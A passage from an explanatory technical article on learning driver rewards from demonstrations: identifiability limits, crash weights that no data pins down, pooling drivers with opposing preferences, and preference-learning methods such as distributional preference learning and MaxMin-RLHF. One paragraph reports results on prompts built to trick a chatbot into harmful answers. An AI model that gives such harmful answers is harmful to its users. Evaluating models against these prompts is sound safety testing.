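| Strength of regulariser (λ) | Fitted crash weight | Crashes predicted in 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.6 | 163 |
| 1 | −5.2 | 5 |
| 0.01 | −9.3 | 0.1 |

All three rows describe the same driver, who never crashed. For the aggressive driver in the merging example, who loses one point per second of delay, the weight in the middle row makes a crash as bad as a 5.2-second delay, so a planner with this reward would accept a crash to save six seconds. Ten times as much crash-free driving would only move the weight to −7.2. A large negative crash weight is therefore not evidence that the demonstrators were careful. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem in their highway study by setting the weight by hand.

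The overall size of the weights is also ambiguous. The choice rule can include a number T for how random the driver is, with the probability of a candidate proportional to exp(R/T). If every weight and T double, the probabilities stay the same. Fitting normally sets T to 1, so extra randomness in the driver appears as smaller weights.

Suppose the cautious driver has weights of 0.5 on seconds and −5 on closeness, and a second driver has the same preferences but chooses with ten times the randomness. Fitting a reward to the second driver's choices gives weights of 0.05 and −0.5. This driver cuts in on 29 per cent of occasions, compared with the cautious driver's 5 per cent, and so looks in the data like someone who hardly cares either way.

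A planner that always picks the highest-scoring option drives identically with either set of weights, since their ratio is the same. The size of the weights matters once a developer combines them with anything fixed. With a hand-set crash weight of −10, a crash counts as much as 20 seconds of delay under the cautious driver's reward and 200 seconds under the erratic twin's. Size also matters when a developer averages weights across drivers, because erratic drivers have smaller weights and so affect the average less.

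### Two rewards that agree in one city and disagree in the next

So far we have treated each trajectory as a single choice with a known outcome. But driving is a sequence of choices, so we can confuse what a driver values now with what the driver expects to gain later.

Suppose a driver can edge into a stream of traffic or stay on the current road. Under one reward, staying is worth 2 points and getting into the stream is worth 4. Drivers in one city give way nine times in ten, so edging forward there is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points on average, and the driver usually does it. A second reward also gives 2 points for staying, but it gives 3.6 for edging forward, whether or not anyone gives way, and nothing for getting in. Under both rewards, edging forward is worth 3.6 on average and staying is worth 2, so they predict the same choices, and no recording from this city can be used to tell which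 reward the driver follows.

In another city, people give way only three times in ten. Edging forward is now worth 1.2 under the first reward, so the planner stays on its road. Under the second it is still worth 3.6, so the planner pushes in front of drivers who don't intend to let it in.

Moving points between stages of a sequence in this way is called reward shaping. Each situation is assigned a number, which can be anything. The reward for each action then goes up by the average number of the next situation and down by the number of the current one. Over a whole drive these changes cancel, apart from the start and the end, so the best behaviour stays the same. Here the number is 4 for having got in and 0 otherwise. But the average depends on how often people give way, so the second reward contains information about the first city's traffic.

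Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom this leaves. They assume a driver who follows the maximum-entropy rule over a long sequence, and an observer who knows the traffic dynamics, the driver's randomness, the rate at which the driver discounts the future, and the exact probability of every action in every situation. Even then, the observer can choose any value v for each situation and find exactly one reward that fits:

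reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × [average of v over the situations that follow]

Here s is a situation, a is an action, π(a|s) is the probability that the driver takes action a in situation s, λ is the driver's randomness and γ is the discount factor. The result follows from counting the unknowns. With 100 situations and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so only three are independent. The driver's behaviour therefore gives only 300 independent values, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

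That proof covers a finite list of situations, but a car's speed and position are continuous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous settings. For a fixed starting point and fixed dynamics, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes to events that the demonstrator has no chance of producing.

Strictly, a crash is not such an event, because a maximum-entropy driver occasionally takes every action, so enough recordings would reveal the crash weight. But if the driver crashes once in a million merges, a developer would need to record many millions of merges.

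Cao and colleagues also point out that many methods in this family tacitly assume that the demonstrator ignores the value of future situations. In a five-second recording, a driver who moves left because of a junction two kilometres ahead would look like one who prefers the left lane. A planner using a reward learned from that recording may move left where there is no junction.

### What a second set of drivers adds

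Observing a driver in the second city would resolve the ambiguity in the example above. Someone who wants to get in would usually stay put there, and someone who likes edging forward would still do it. More generally, Cao and colleagues prove that if two drivers share a reward but face different dynamics, or discount the future differently, their combined behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant, which affects no choice, provided the two settings differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the settings are too similar if one shaping in the first and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward, because both drivers' behaviour then fits that wrong reward.

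A developer can check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix built from the dynamics and discount factors of the two settings, as Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The rank is the number of independent pieces of information the matrix holds. With n situations, the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated worlds with 18 situations each, the rank was always the required 35.

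Real traffic includes conditions, such as the weather, that change independently of the driver and of everything else in the situation. Rolland and colleagues show that when any such condition is present, no number of drivers is enough to identify the reward. For example, a driver's liking for sunshine doesn't affect any of their decisions, so their behaviour can't reveal it.

A planner needs a reward that leads to the right driving in the new place, even if that reward doesn't show whether the demonstrators liked sunshine. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this too. Every reward that fits the observed drivers leads to the best behaviour in a new setting if, and only if, watching a further driver there would add no information about the reward. When the condition fails, at least one reward fits all the recordings but leads to worse behaviour there.

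One experiment tested this in a grid of 400 situations where wind pushes the agent. The wind made the reward unidentifiable. But after four experts, each with a different wind pattern, further experts added nothing, and a reward fitted to those four gave the best behaviour under new wind patterns. This suggests that a few well-chosen traffic conditions can be more useful than many similar ones.

The results above assume perfect knowledge of the dynamics, which nobody has for human traffic. If two cities differ only slightly, they may pass the rank test even though small errors in the estimated dynamics overwhelm the difference. Rolland and colleagues therefore supply a safety margin. A number that measures how clearly the matrix passes must exceed the error in the estimated dynamics by a factor that grows with the number of actions and is about 2.8 for five actions and a discount factor of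 0.9. Cao and colleagues also say that two settings need to differ clearly, not just technically.

When there is only one setting and no extra information, a developer must choose among the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose taking the average, or centroid, of a bounded set of them, chosen so as not to favour any behaviour in advance. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator whose behaviour is fully known, the average reward for an action is, apart from rescaling, the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it.

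The average reward contains no information beyond the policy, which weakens the usual case for learning a reward instead of a policy. In Lazzati and Metelli's grid simulations, using the average reward in a new setting mostly reproduced the demonstrator's actions. If a learned reward transfers better than imitation, the improvement must come from something else, such as well-chosen features or data from other settings.

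The crash problem also affects their formula. An action that nobody demonstrated has an estimated probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Lazzati and Metelli replace very small probabilities with a threshold that the analyst sets. An undemonstrated crash gets a reward of −4.6 with a threshold of 0.01 and −9.2 with a threshold of 0.0001. In their version for a demonstrator who always acts perfectly, the demonstrated action earns 1 and every alternative in that situation earns 0, so a crash scores the same as a slightly late lane change.

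### Mistakes that look like preferences

All of these results assume that a driver's behaviour follows from their reward in a known way. But people misjudge gaps, look at their phones and forget to check their mirrors. A recording shows only the manoeuvre, which could have very different explanations.

A driver who perfectly maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimizes the opposite reward. A driver who wants nothing and acts by reflex could behave the same way. More recordings can't separate these explanations because all three fit every possible recording equally well. Simplicity is little help in choosing between the first two, because the second adds little more than two minus signs. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe this problem in their 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

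Ordinary lapses are harder to rule out than the idea that motorists are trying to crash and failing, which no engineer would accept. Suppose the cautious driver from the merging example fails to notice the nearest car on one merge in five, and then chooses as if the closeness were zero. Over many merges, this driver waits 49 per cent of the time, merges gently 34 per cent and cuts in 17 per cent.

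Two weights can reproduce those three frequencies exactly, so the fit looks perfect and more recordings of the same merge wouldn't reveal the error. The fitted weights are −0.04 on seconds saved and −0.97 on closeness, whereas the true ones are 0.5 and −5. A driver who cares a great deal about distance but sometimes doesn't look therefore appears to care about it only about a fifth as much. If the developer then adds a penalty of one point for hard braking, the planner won't brake hard to avoid half a unit of closeness, because avoiding it is worth only about half a point under the fitted weights, instead of 2.5 points under the true ones.

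Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tried to infer drivers' lapses of attention. In their model, a driver first decides which objects to attend to and then plans as if the others didn't exist. Attending to an object takes mental effort, so sensible drivers ignore whatever doesn't affect the plan. Each driver also has biases, such as a habit of overlooking ice. The method looks for the biases that make the recorded driving most probable.

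They first tested ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on an inattentive driver. In a small grid world, they simulated 100 drives by someone who tends to overlook ice. They gave the method the true reward but let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and discounting. The best fit was still poor. The simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

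In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, the attention-aware method recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but it did worse on parked cars. The simulation's penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even drivers biased towards overlooking parked cars attend to them, and their behaviour shows little sign of the bias. The method therefore reveals least about habits of overlooking the most dangerous objects.

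Banerjee and colleagues also used ten scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, chosen because the car had to yield, merge or change lanes among other vehicles. From 80 trajectories per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, the method recovered three biases concerning how other vehicles were moving. However, the inattentive drivers were simulated, and each one fixed its attention at the start and never looked again. The method also has to be given the reward to infer the driver's attention, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward by assuming perfect attention. A developer knows neither the reward nor the attention of real motorists, and Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring both together and testing on human behaviour to later work.

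### How much a developer can recover

The theorems allow for almost any reward, but a developer can usually rule most rewards out. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features makes it much easier to identify. Rolland and colleagues show this with a 400-situation model of a company's investment decisions. Without restrictions, two experts were not enough to identify the reward, because productivity changes independently of the company. When the researchers assumed that the reward combined three known features, the same two experts were enough to determine all three weights exactly.

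A driving reward with eight or ten readable features benefits in the same way, which is a good reason to use one. But the assumption has to be true. If drivers care about something the list omits, the fit will assign its effect to whichever listed features vary with it. Levine and colleagues intended their learned rewards for use in new environments, but only where the component features are well defined. For example, "distance from the lane marking" has no clear value on an unmarked road.

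It also helps to define rewards by outcomes. The reward that failed in the second city was for edging into traffic, and its value reflected how often people gave way in the first city. A reward for getting into traffic, combined with local data on how often people give way, would transfer correctly. This assumes that drivers care about the outcome rather than the action, which seems reasonable for most manoeuvres.

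Other kinds of data can fill some of these gaps. Eye-tracking cameras can help distinguish a driver who saw the cyclist and passed closely from one who never looked. Preference comparisons can cover crashes that no demonstrator produced, although the answers then reflect the annotators' preferences, not the drivers'. There seems to be little reason for a developer to use the demonstrators' own weight on crashes, since a rule can exclude any candidate plan that would lead to one.

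None of these measures removes the most important assumption for driver types, which is that all the drivers share one reward. The theorems about several drivers require this, so any difference in behaviour must come from the drivers' surroundings. If drivers in Pittsburgh turn left earlier than drivers in Las Vegas, they may want the same things but expect oncoming traffic to wait, or they may be more willing to take a risk. A method that assumes a shared reward will attribute the whole difference to the traffic in either case.

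Recording the same people in both places would separate the two explanations. Rolland and colleagues suggest an easier option: observing one expert in an environment that changes over time while the reward stays the same. For driving, that could mean following the same commuters through rush hour and quiet Sundays, assuming that being late for work doesn't change what they want. Anonymous drone footage can't supply such data, but nuPlan could if the same operators drove in more than one of its four cities. An auditor should ask its developers for a record of who drove where.

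## Choose how to represent drivers who want different things

Most recordings mix people who make different trade-offs, so the assumption of a shared reward rarely holds. The recordings also don't show which driver makes which trade-offs. A developer can still fit a pooled reward to everyone, but the result can be far from a reasonable average, as the merging example shows.

### Two drivers, one reward

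Suppose the recordings contain equal numbers of choices from the cautious and the aggressive driver, always among waiting, merging gently and cutting in. A developer fits one reward to all of them without a regulariser. The fit reproduces the overall frequencies exactly, but the weights are −0.056 on seconds saved and +0.293 on closeness. Both weights have the wrong sign, because both drivers like saving time and dislike being near other cars.

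The error matters once the car has a new option, such as following the car ahead closely without saving any time.

| Candidate | Seconds saved | Closeness | Cautious: reward | Aggressive: reward | Share of recorded choices | Pooled: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.2% | 0 |
| Merge gently | 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 32.4% | −0.02 |
| Cut in | 4 | 0.9 | −2.5 | 2.2 | 34.5% | 0.04 |
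| Follow closely | 0 | 0.9 | −4.5 | −1.8 | Not offered | 0.26 |

The pooled reward is highest for following closely, which both drivers rank last. It also predicts that people would follow closely in 30 per cent of cases, whereas these two drivers would do so in about 1 per cent.

The cause is the gentle merge. Cutting in saves exactly twice as much time as merging gently but has three times the closeness, so the effect of time cancels out in this formula:

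weight on closeness = ln[P(wait) × P(cut in) / P(merge gently)²] / 0.3

For each driver alone, the formula gives the true weight, −5 or −2. Pooling combines one driver's frequent waiting with the other's frequent cutting in, which makes the compromise between waiting and cutting in seem unpopular. A single reward can explain that pattern only if it gives closeness a positive weight.

This example is constructed, and the effect occurs only when the drivers want opposing things and appear in similar numbers. With these two drivers, both signs are wrong when the aggressive driver makes about 40 to 60 per cent of the choices, and the sign on closeness stays wrong up to about 80 per cent. The effect also requires time saved and closeness to rise together in the recorded candidates. If those candidates had included following closely, the fitted weights would have had the right signs, at about +0.6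 and −2.6.

More recordings of the same three options wouldn't help, because the fit is already exact. A regulariser would shrink the weights, but the weight on closeness would still have the wrong sign. Drivers in real traffic choose among more varied options, so complete reversals are probably uncommon.

A pooled reward can misdescribe every driver even when its weights have the right signs. The weights of +0.6 and −2.6 make the planner merge gently, which is each driver's second choice. They also predict gentle merges about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent in the data.

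### One reward for each driver

If the developer knows who drove when, the simplest alternative is to fit a separate reward to each person. *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2019) did this for four people in a driving simulator. Each person drove around an oval track with a target speed of 50 km/h, for 15 minutes alone and 15 minutes among seven slow vehicles.

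The planner in this study tries to stay in its lane, hold the target speed, limit acceleration and keep a safe distance from other vehicles. The safe distance is a fixed minimum plus the car's speed multiplied by a number of seconds. The researchers estimated the minimum from the shortest distances each driver kept, and the number of seconds from the point at which traffic began to change how the driver drove. They also estimated how far each driver would compromise one aim to meet another.

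The most cautious driver had a minimum distance of 13.6 metres and a time gap of 7 seconds, while a driver with professional test-driving training had 5.89 metres and 3.84 seconds. At 50 km/h, these settings give safe distances of about 111 metres for the cautious driver and 59 metres for the trained driver. A single fit to pooled data would have given both drivers the same distance.

These settings only influence which acceptable plan the planner chooses and don't override its collision avoidance, so the resulting planners aren't exact copies of their drivers. For example, three of the four people exceeded the target speed on the straights, but the planners almost never did.

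This approach needs a lot of data from each person. Menner and colleagues had half an hour of data per driver, far more than a drone recording such as highD provides. They also expect drivers to behave differently on a fast motorway, where the planner might need another set of parameters. A personal reward also contains no information about how other people differ, so it helps a developer little with a new passenger.

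One driver's reward may also vary over time. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, recorded one person following another car in a simulator, with nine scenarios repeated 30 times each. They divided the drives into three-second segments and fitted separate reward weights to each. They then fitted a joint probability distribution to all the weights. Sampling from it gives plausible weights for the driver at a given moment.

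Some of that variation is probably estimation error, since three seconds is very little data. Random draws are useful for simulating varied traffic but are a poor way for a planner to estimate how much closeness its passenger will accept.

### Sorting drivers into types

When the recordings aren't labelled by driver type, a developer can estimate the types and their rewards together. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) does this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and refitting the model.

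The developer chooses the number of types and gives each one random starting weights and a share of the population. The program then calculates how likely each driver is to belong to each type:

P(type j | driver) ∝ share of type j × product of the probabilities of the driver's choices under reward j

Next, it refits each type's reward weights by inverse reinforcement learning, counting each driver's data in proportion to these probabilities. If a driver has a 70 per cent chance of being aggressive, their data counts 70 per cent towards the aggressive reward and 30 per cent towards the cautious one. It also updates each type's share to the average probability of that type across drivers. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

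In the merging example, if the types are equally common, a driver who cuts in once has a 93 per cent chance of being aggressive. A driver who merges gently once still has about a 45 per cent chance of being aggressive, so one gentle merge gives almost no information about the driver's type.

Fitting a mixture of driver types requires several choices from each driver. If each driver appears only once, the data contain only the three overall choice frequencies, which the pooled reward already matches exactly. A population of two opposed types then looks the same in the data as one in which everyone has the pooled reward, no matter how many drivers are observed.

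We can tell these populations apart by observing two choices from each driver. If every driver had the pooled reward, about 23 per cent would wait on one occasion and cut in on the other. If the population were a mix of one cautious type and one aggressive type, only about 7 per cent would, because most drivers who wait once will wait or merge gently the next time.

Two choices per driver still can't determine the rewards. The five unknowns are two weights for each type and the share of aggressive drivers. With two types, the frequencies of pairs of choices give only four independent numbers, so many different pairs of rewards fit equally well. With three choices per driver and enough drivers, the solution is unique. Real merges vary, which adds information, but they also involve more than two features.

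This is a serious problem for motorway recordings. Most drivers who change lanes in highD do so only once while on camera. The camera measures that lane change many times, but the measurements aren't separate choices. A driver who hasn't seen a car in the mirror will usually overlook it for several measurements in a row. If the program treats each measurement as independent evidence, it becomes far too certain about the driver's type.

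Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested their method in a version of the highway simulator that Abbeel and Ng used. One person acted out four styles, which differed in whether the driver avoided or caused collisions and whether leaving the road mattered. The program grouped drives lasting between ten seconds and two minutes into six clusters. Given a new drive in one of the styles, it used the clusters to work out how to continue. It did better than both a learner that ignored the earlier drives and one that pooled them all.

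The styles in that test were deliberately extreme, and real drivers' styles overlap more. According to *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022), existing methods for unlabeled data fail to learn the underlying rewards when several intentions share some of the demonstrations. Gentle merges are an example of shared demonstrations, since both of our drivers make them often.

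The result can also depend on the random starting point, so Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, suggest grouping the demonstrations by their features and starting from those groups. Choosing too many types is sometimes harmless. In a small grid world with two kinds of traveller, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues asked for five clusters and got the two correct ones plus three copies of them.

The method groups trajectories, so a cluster may not correspond to a type of driver. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who goes carefully to the shops one day and rushes to a meeting the next. Those trips could fall into different clusters, and a cluster could also reflect rain or a difficult junction. To find types of drivers, the developer must know which trips each person made and assign all of that person's trips to the same cluster.

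### A range of rewards

Drivers may also vary continuously rather than fall into a few types. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, learned a distribution over cost functions, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They used 270 recorded drives through two roundabouts, one in Germany and one in the United States. They chose drives with little interaction with other cars, so the results don't show how close to other cars people are willing to drive.

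The cost function has three features: acceleration, jerk, and the difference between the car's speed and a desired speed that depends on the curve of the road. The researchers compared a single cost function for all drivers with two ways of representing differences between drivers.

One method used expectation-maximisation to sort the drives into three groups by their measured features, then fitted one cost to each group. Unlike the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, this method assumes that people who drive alike also want similar things. The other method fitted a cost to every training drive. For a new driver, it found the 19 most similar drives and averaged their cost weights, with closer matches counting for more.

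On 60 drives not used in training, the average prediction error was 9.91 metres with a single cost, 8.67 metres with the mixture and 6.46 metres with the 19 similar drives. The last figure is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers tried several numbers of similar drives and reported the best result.

Individual fits can be noisy. In simulated data, the method worked best when it used only the most similar drive. In the real data, its error fell as it averaged over more drives. Sun and colleagues attribute this to measurement noise and sparse data, so some of the apparent variety between individual drivers came from errors in the fits.

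Ten students who knew about self-driving technology took part in two user studies. In the first, they watched 60 videos of drives generated from the three group costs and said whether each driver seemed to be tracking a desired speed, minimising acceleration or doing neither. Their answers matched the groups well. In the second, they compared simulated drives with the real ones and judged that both new methods imitated the drivers better than the single cost did.

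These studies show that the rewards produce recognisable and fairly realistic driving styles, but not what the recorded drivers wanted. For example, the rewards assumed the same desired speed for every driver on a given curve, so someone who wanted to go faster would look like someone who cared little about speed. The students judged resemblance and weren't asked which car they would rather ride in.

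### Starting from a prior and updating it

A new passenger has usually supplied little or no data, so the planner can start from a prior, which is a set of beliefs about which rewards are common, and update it as the passenger makes choices. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use their clusters as a prior. After a short drive, the planner uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the passenger belongs to each type. It then plans with the average of the types' rewards, weighted by those probabilities.

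If the planner has no information about the passenger and the two types are equally common, the average weights are 0.75 on seconds saved and −3.5 on closeness. The car merges gently, and following closely ranks last. The pooled reward came from the same two drivers, but its weights had the wrong signs because the drivers' choices were averaged before fitting. Averaging the rewards after fitting avoids this, although erratic drivers still have less influence.

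Suppose the passenger then takes the wheel and cuts in once. The probability that they are aggressive rises to 93 per cent, and the planner starts cutting in too. If only 10 per cent of the population is aggressive, the same cut-in raises the probability to 59 per cent, and the planner still merges gently. A planner that uses a prior from a city with many aggressive drivers could therefore overestimate how likely a passenger elsewhere is to be aggressive.

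The prior can also lead the planner to assign a high probability to a type that doesn't fit the passenger. Someone far more cautious than either known type would nearly always wait, and after two waits the planner would assign a 99 per cent probability to the ordinary cautious type. The probabilities across the known types must add up to one, so the planner can't assign any to the passenger being a new type.

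A continuous prior avoids this by allowing any weight but treating unusual ones as less likely. Suppose drivers' weights on closeness average −3.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate from a new driver's data alone is −8, with a standard error of 2. If both distributions are normal, the combined estimate is −4.4. If sixteen times as much data still gave −8, the standard error would fall to 0.5 and the combined estimate would be −7.1.

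This also helps with weights that can't be estimated from a person's own driving, because the prior leaves them at the group's average instead of zero. But that average is just as uninformative if the group never faced the relevant situation. Some methods apply the same idea by splitting the weights into a shared part and a local part, and a neural planner can take driving style as an extra input.

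### When the raters disagree

Preference comparisons have the same problem when a developer combines the answers of people who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity.

Ordinary preference learning provably ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs of options, and a model that can give any option any score.

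Suppose 60 of 100 raters have the aggressive driver's weights, the other 40 have the cautious driver's, and each rater always picks the plan with the higher reward.

| Plan | Aggressive raters: reward | Cautious raters: reward | Comparisons won | Average reward | Lower of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Merge gently | 1.4 | −0.5 | 50% | 0.64 | −0.5 |
| Cut in | 2.2 | −2.5 | 60% | 0.32 | −2.5 |

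Cutting in wins the most comparisons, although merging gently has the higher average reward. The cautious raters object to cutting in more strongly than the others favour it, but a comparison records only which plan someone prefers. The cautious raters would give the same answers if their dislike were a hundred times stronger. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

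The winner also depends on which other plans the raters see, even if those plans are nobody's first choice. Suppose the developer adds a clumsy merge that saves one second with a closeness of 0.4. Everyone prefers the gentle merge to the clumsy one, but the cautious raters prefer the clumsy merge to cutting in. The gentle merge now wins 67 per cent of its comparisons and cutting in still wins 60 per cent, so the gentle merge becomes the winner.

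Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. With the original three plans, the cautious raters could claim to prefer the gentle merge to waiting. The gentle merge would then win 70 per cent of its comparisons and beat cutting in, the plan these raters like least.

#### Finding the disagreement

Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model learns a mean and a standard deviation for each option and fits them with this rule:

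P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Another version learns the probability of each of several fixed scores. The method also reports r², the proportion of the variation in scores that the visible features explain. A low r² suggests that something hidden is affecting the answers.

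Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without labels.

They then applied a cautious rule, scoring each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range instead of its average. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, this cut how often the version with fixed scores preferred the harmful answer from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 per cent. An ordinary reward preferred the harmful answer 25.1 per cent of the time, less often than the fixed-score version did with average scores, so the improvement came from the cautious rule and not from the distribution alone.

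Such a rule could protect a minority of cautious raters. If the model recovered the rewards in the table, the bottom 10 per cent of scores for cutting in would be −2.5, and the planner would wait. If only 5 per cent of raters were cautious, the group would be smaller than the 10 per cent threshold, and the planner would cut in. A threshold of 1 per cent would still protect them. The developer therefore has to decide how small a group the rule should protect.

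Wide disagreement among raters could come from a cautious minority, unclear instructions or inattentive raters, and the model can't distinguish between these causes. If impatient raters strongly disliked waiting, the same rule would lower the score for waiting.

#### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts raters into groups, then chooses the behaviour that gives the worst-off group the highest reward. It finds the groups with expectation-maximisation, assigning each rater to the reward that best explains all of that rater's comparisons. Raters can remain anonymous to the developer, but the data must show which comparisons came from the same person.

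Their experiments also use language models, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. A single reward correctly predicted 70 per cent of one group's preferences when the two groups were the same size, but only 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large. Accuracy for the larger group was 72 per cent, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss how badly the reward predicted the smaller group's preferences.

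The clustering put all 60 simulated raters in the correct one of two groups after four rounds. In one of the three datasets, the max-min model's answers beat the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's, compared with 56 and 52 per cent for a single reward trained on equal groups. The evaluation used only 50 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, so small differences mean little.

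In the merging example, max-min selects waiting, which has the highest value in the last column of the table. It would do the same if only one rater in a thousand were cautious, as long as the clustering found that rater. This strongly protects a minority, but it can also let one unusual group decide how the car drives for everyone.

The result also depends on where each group's rewards are set to zero. Comparisons show only differences in reward, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its answers. In the table, waiting scores zero for both groups. If the developer instead measures how far each plan falls short of each group's favourite, waiting falls 2.2 short for the aggressive raters and cutting in falls 2.5 short for the cautious raters. Merging gently falls no more than 0.8 short for either group, so max-min now selects merging gently. The comparison data can't determine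 the zero point, so the developer has to justify the choice.

*MPO* (2025) reports that max-min training can be unstable and that learning several reward models takes a lot of computation. The instability matters less for a planner that scores a short list of candidates, because the planner can compare the groups' scores directly.

### Choosing the target in advance

Clustering produces several rewards but doesn't show which one the car should use. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, makes this criticism and proposes that the designer choose the social behaviour before fitting the reward. It starts with IQ-Learn, which learns the long-term value of each action from demonstrations and calculates the reward from those values.

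The demonstrations come from three simulated drivers at a junction without traffic lights. An egoistic driver cares about its own progress, an altruistic one cares only about its effect on other cars, and a prosocial one gives both equal weight. IQ-Learn fitted one reward to an equal mixture of their demonstrations. The table compares the resulting driver with these three and with drivers whose target Koev specified.

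| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic demonstrator | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Prosocial demonstrator | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Altruistic demonstrator | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Pooled reward | 18% | 23.6% | 58.4% |
| Mixture with egoistic target | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Mixture with prosocial target | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Mixture with altruistic target | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The pooled driver is more hesitant than an average of its demonstrators. It reached its destination on only 23.6 per cent of trips, compared with their average of 41 per cent. It also collided less often than any of them, apparently mainly because it stood still half the time.

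To set a target, Koev combines two hand-written scores, one for the car's own progress and one for its effect on nearby cars:

target = cos(α) × own progress + sin(α) × effect on others

The designer chooses the angle α, which is 0° for an egoistic car, 45° for a prosocial one and 90° for an altruistic one. The fitting then pulls the learned reward towards this target while still matching it to all the demonstrations. With the prosocial target, the car arrived about twice as often as the pooled driver, but it also collided more.

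This method helps auditors because the designer has to state the intended behaviour, so they can compare it with what the car does and see when the method misses its target. For example, the driver with the 45° target came out at 30° by the same measure, while the one with the 90° target came out at 131° and hardly moved.

The social score still depends on what the designer includes. It rewards yielding to nearby cars and penalises forcing them to slow down, but leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. The experiment shows that a designer can steer what a planner learns from mixed data. However, Koev used only simulated demonstrators, and all three collided on at least a quarter of trips, so none of them would be safe on a road.

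### Which representation suits which data

| Representation | Data needed | Suitable purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | Recordings without driver labels | Predicting familiar choices by a similar mix of drivers | May describe nobody, and can reverse a weight |
| One reward per driver | Plenty of varied driving from each known person | Modelling that person, or offering their own style | Says little about new people or unfamiliar traffic |
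| Clusters | Several separate choices from each driver | Finding types and predicting how they differ | Clusters may reflect trips or roads instead of people |
| Distribution over rewards | Many drives that cover the range of behaviour | Simulating or predicting varied traffic | Estimation error can look like variety |
| Prior with updating | A well-studied group and a few choices from the new person | Adapting to a new passenger | Can misread people who are unlike the group |
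| Distributional preference learning | Comparisons without rater labels | Finding and avoiding plans that divide the raters | Doesn't explain the disagreement |
| Max-min | Comparisons that can be grouped by rater, and a justified starting point for each group | Protecting a small group from the majority | One unusual group can decide the outcome |
| Target chosen by the designer | Mixed demonstrations and an explicit social score | Giving an auditor a stated behaviour to check | Repeats whatever the designer left out |

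## Adapt a neural planner to a style or a person

Many recent planners are single neural networks that turn camera images into a trajectory, so they have no reward weights for a developer to edit. Developers can instead condition the network, by giving it a description of the desired driving style as an extra input, or fine-tune it, by training the finished network further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Either way, they assume that the car's style can change while its safety stays the same.

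### From a questionnaire to a trajectory

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use both methods in *Drive My Way*. They recruited 30 people, who filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each person then drove 20 scenarios with a steering wheel and pedals in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The scenarios included overtaking, merging, crossing junctions and braking for pedestrians.

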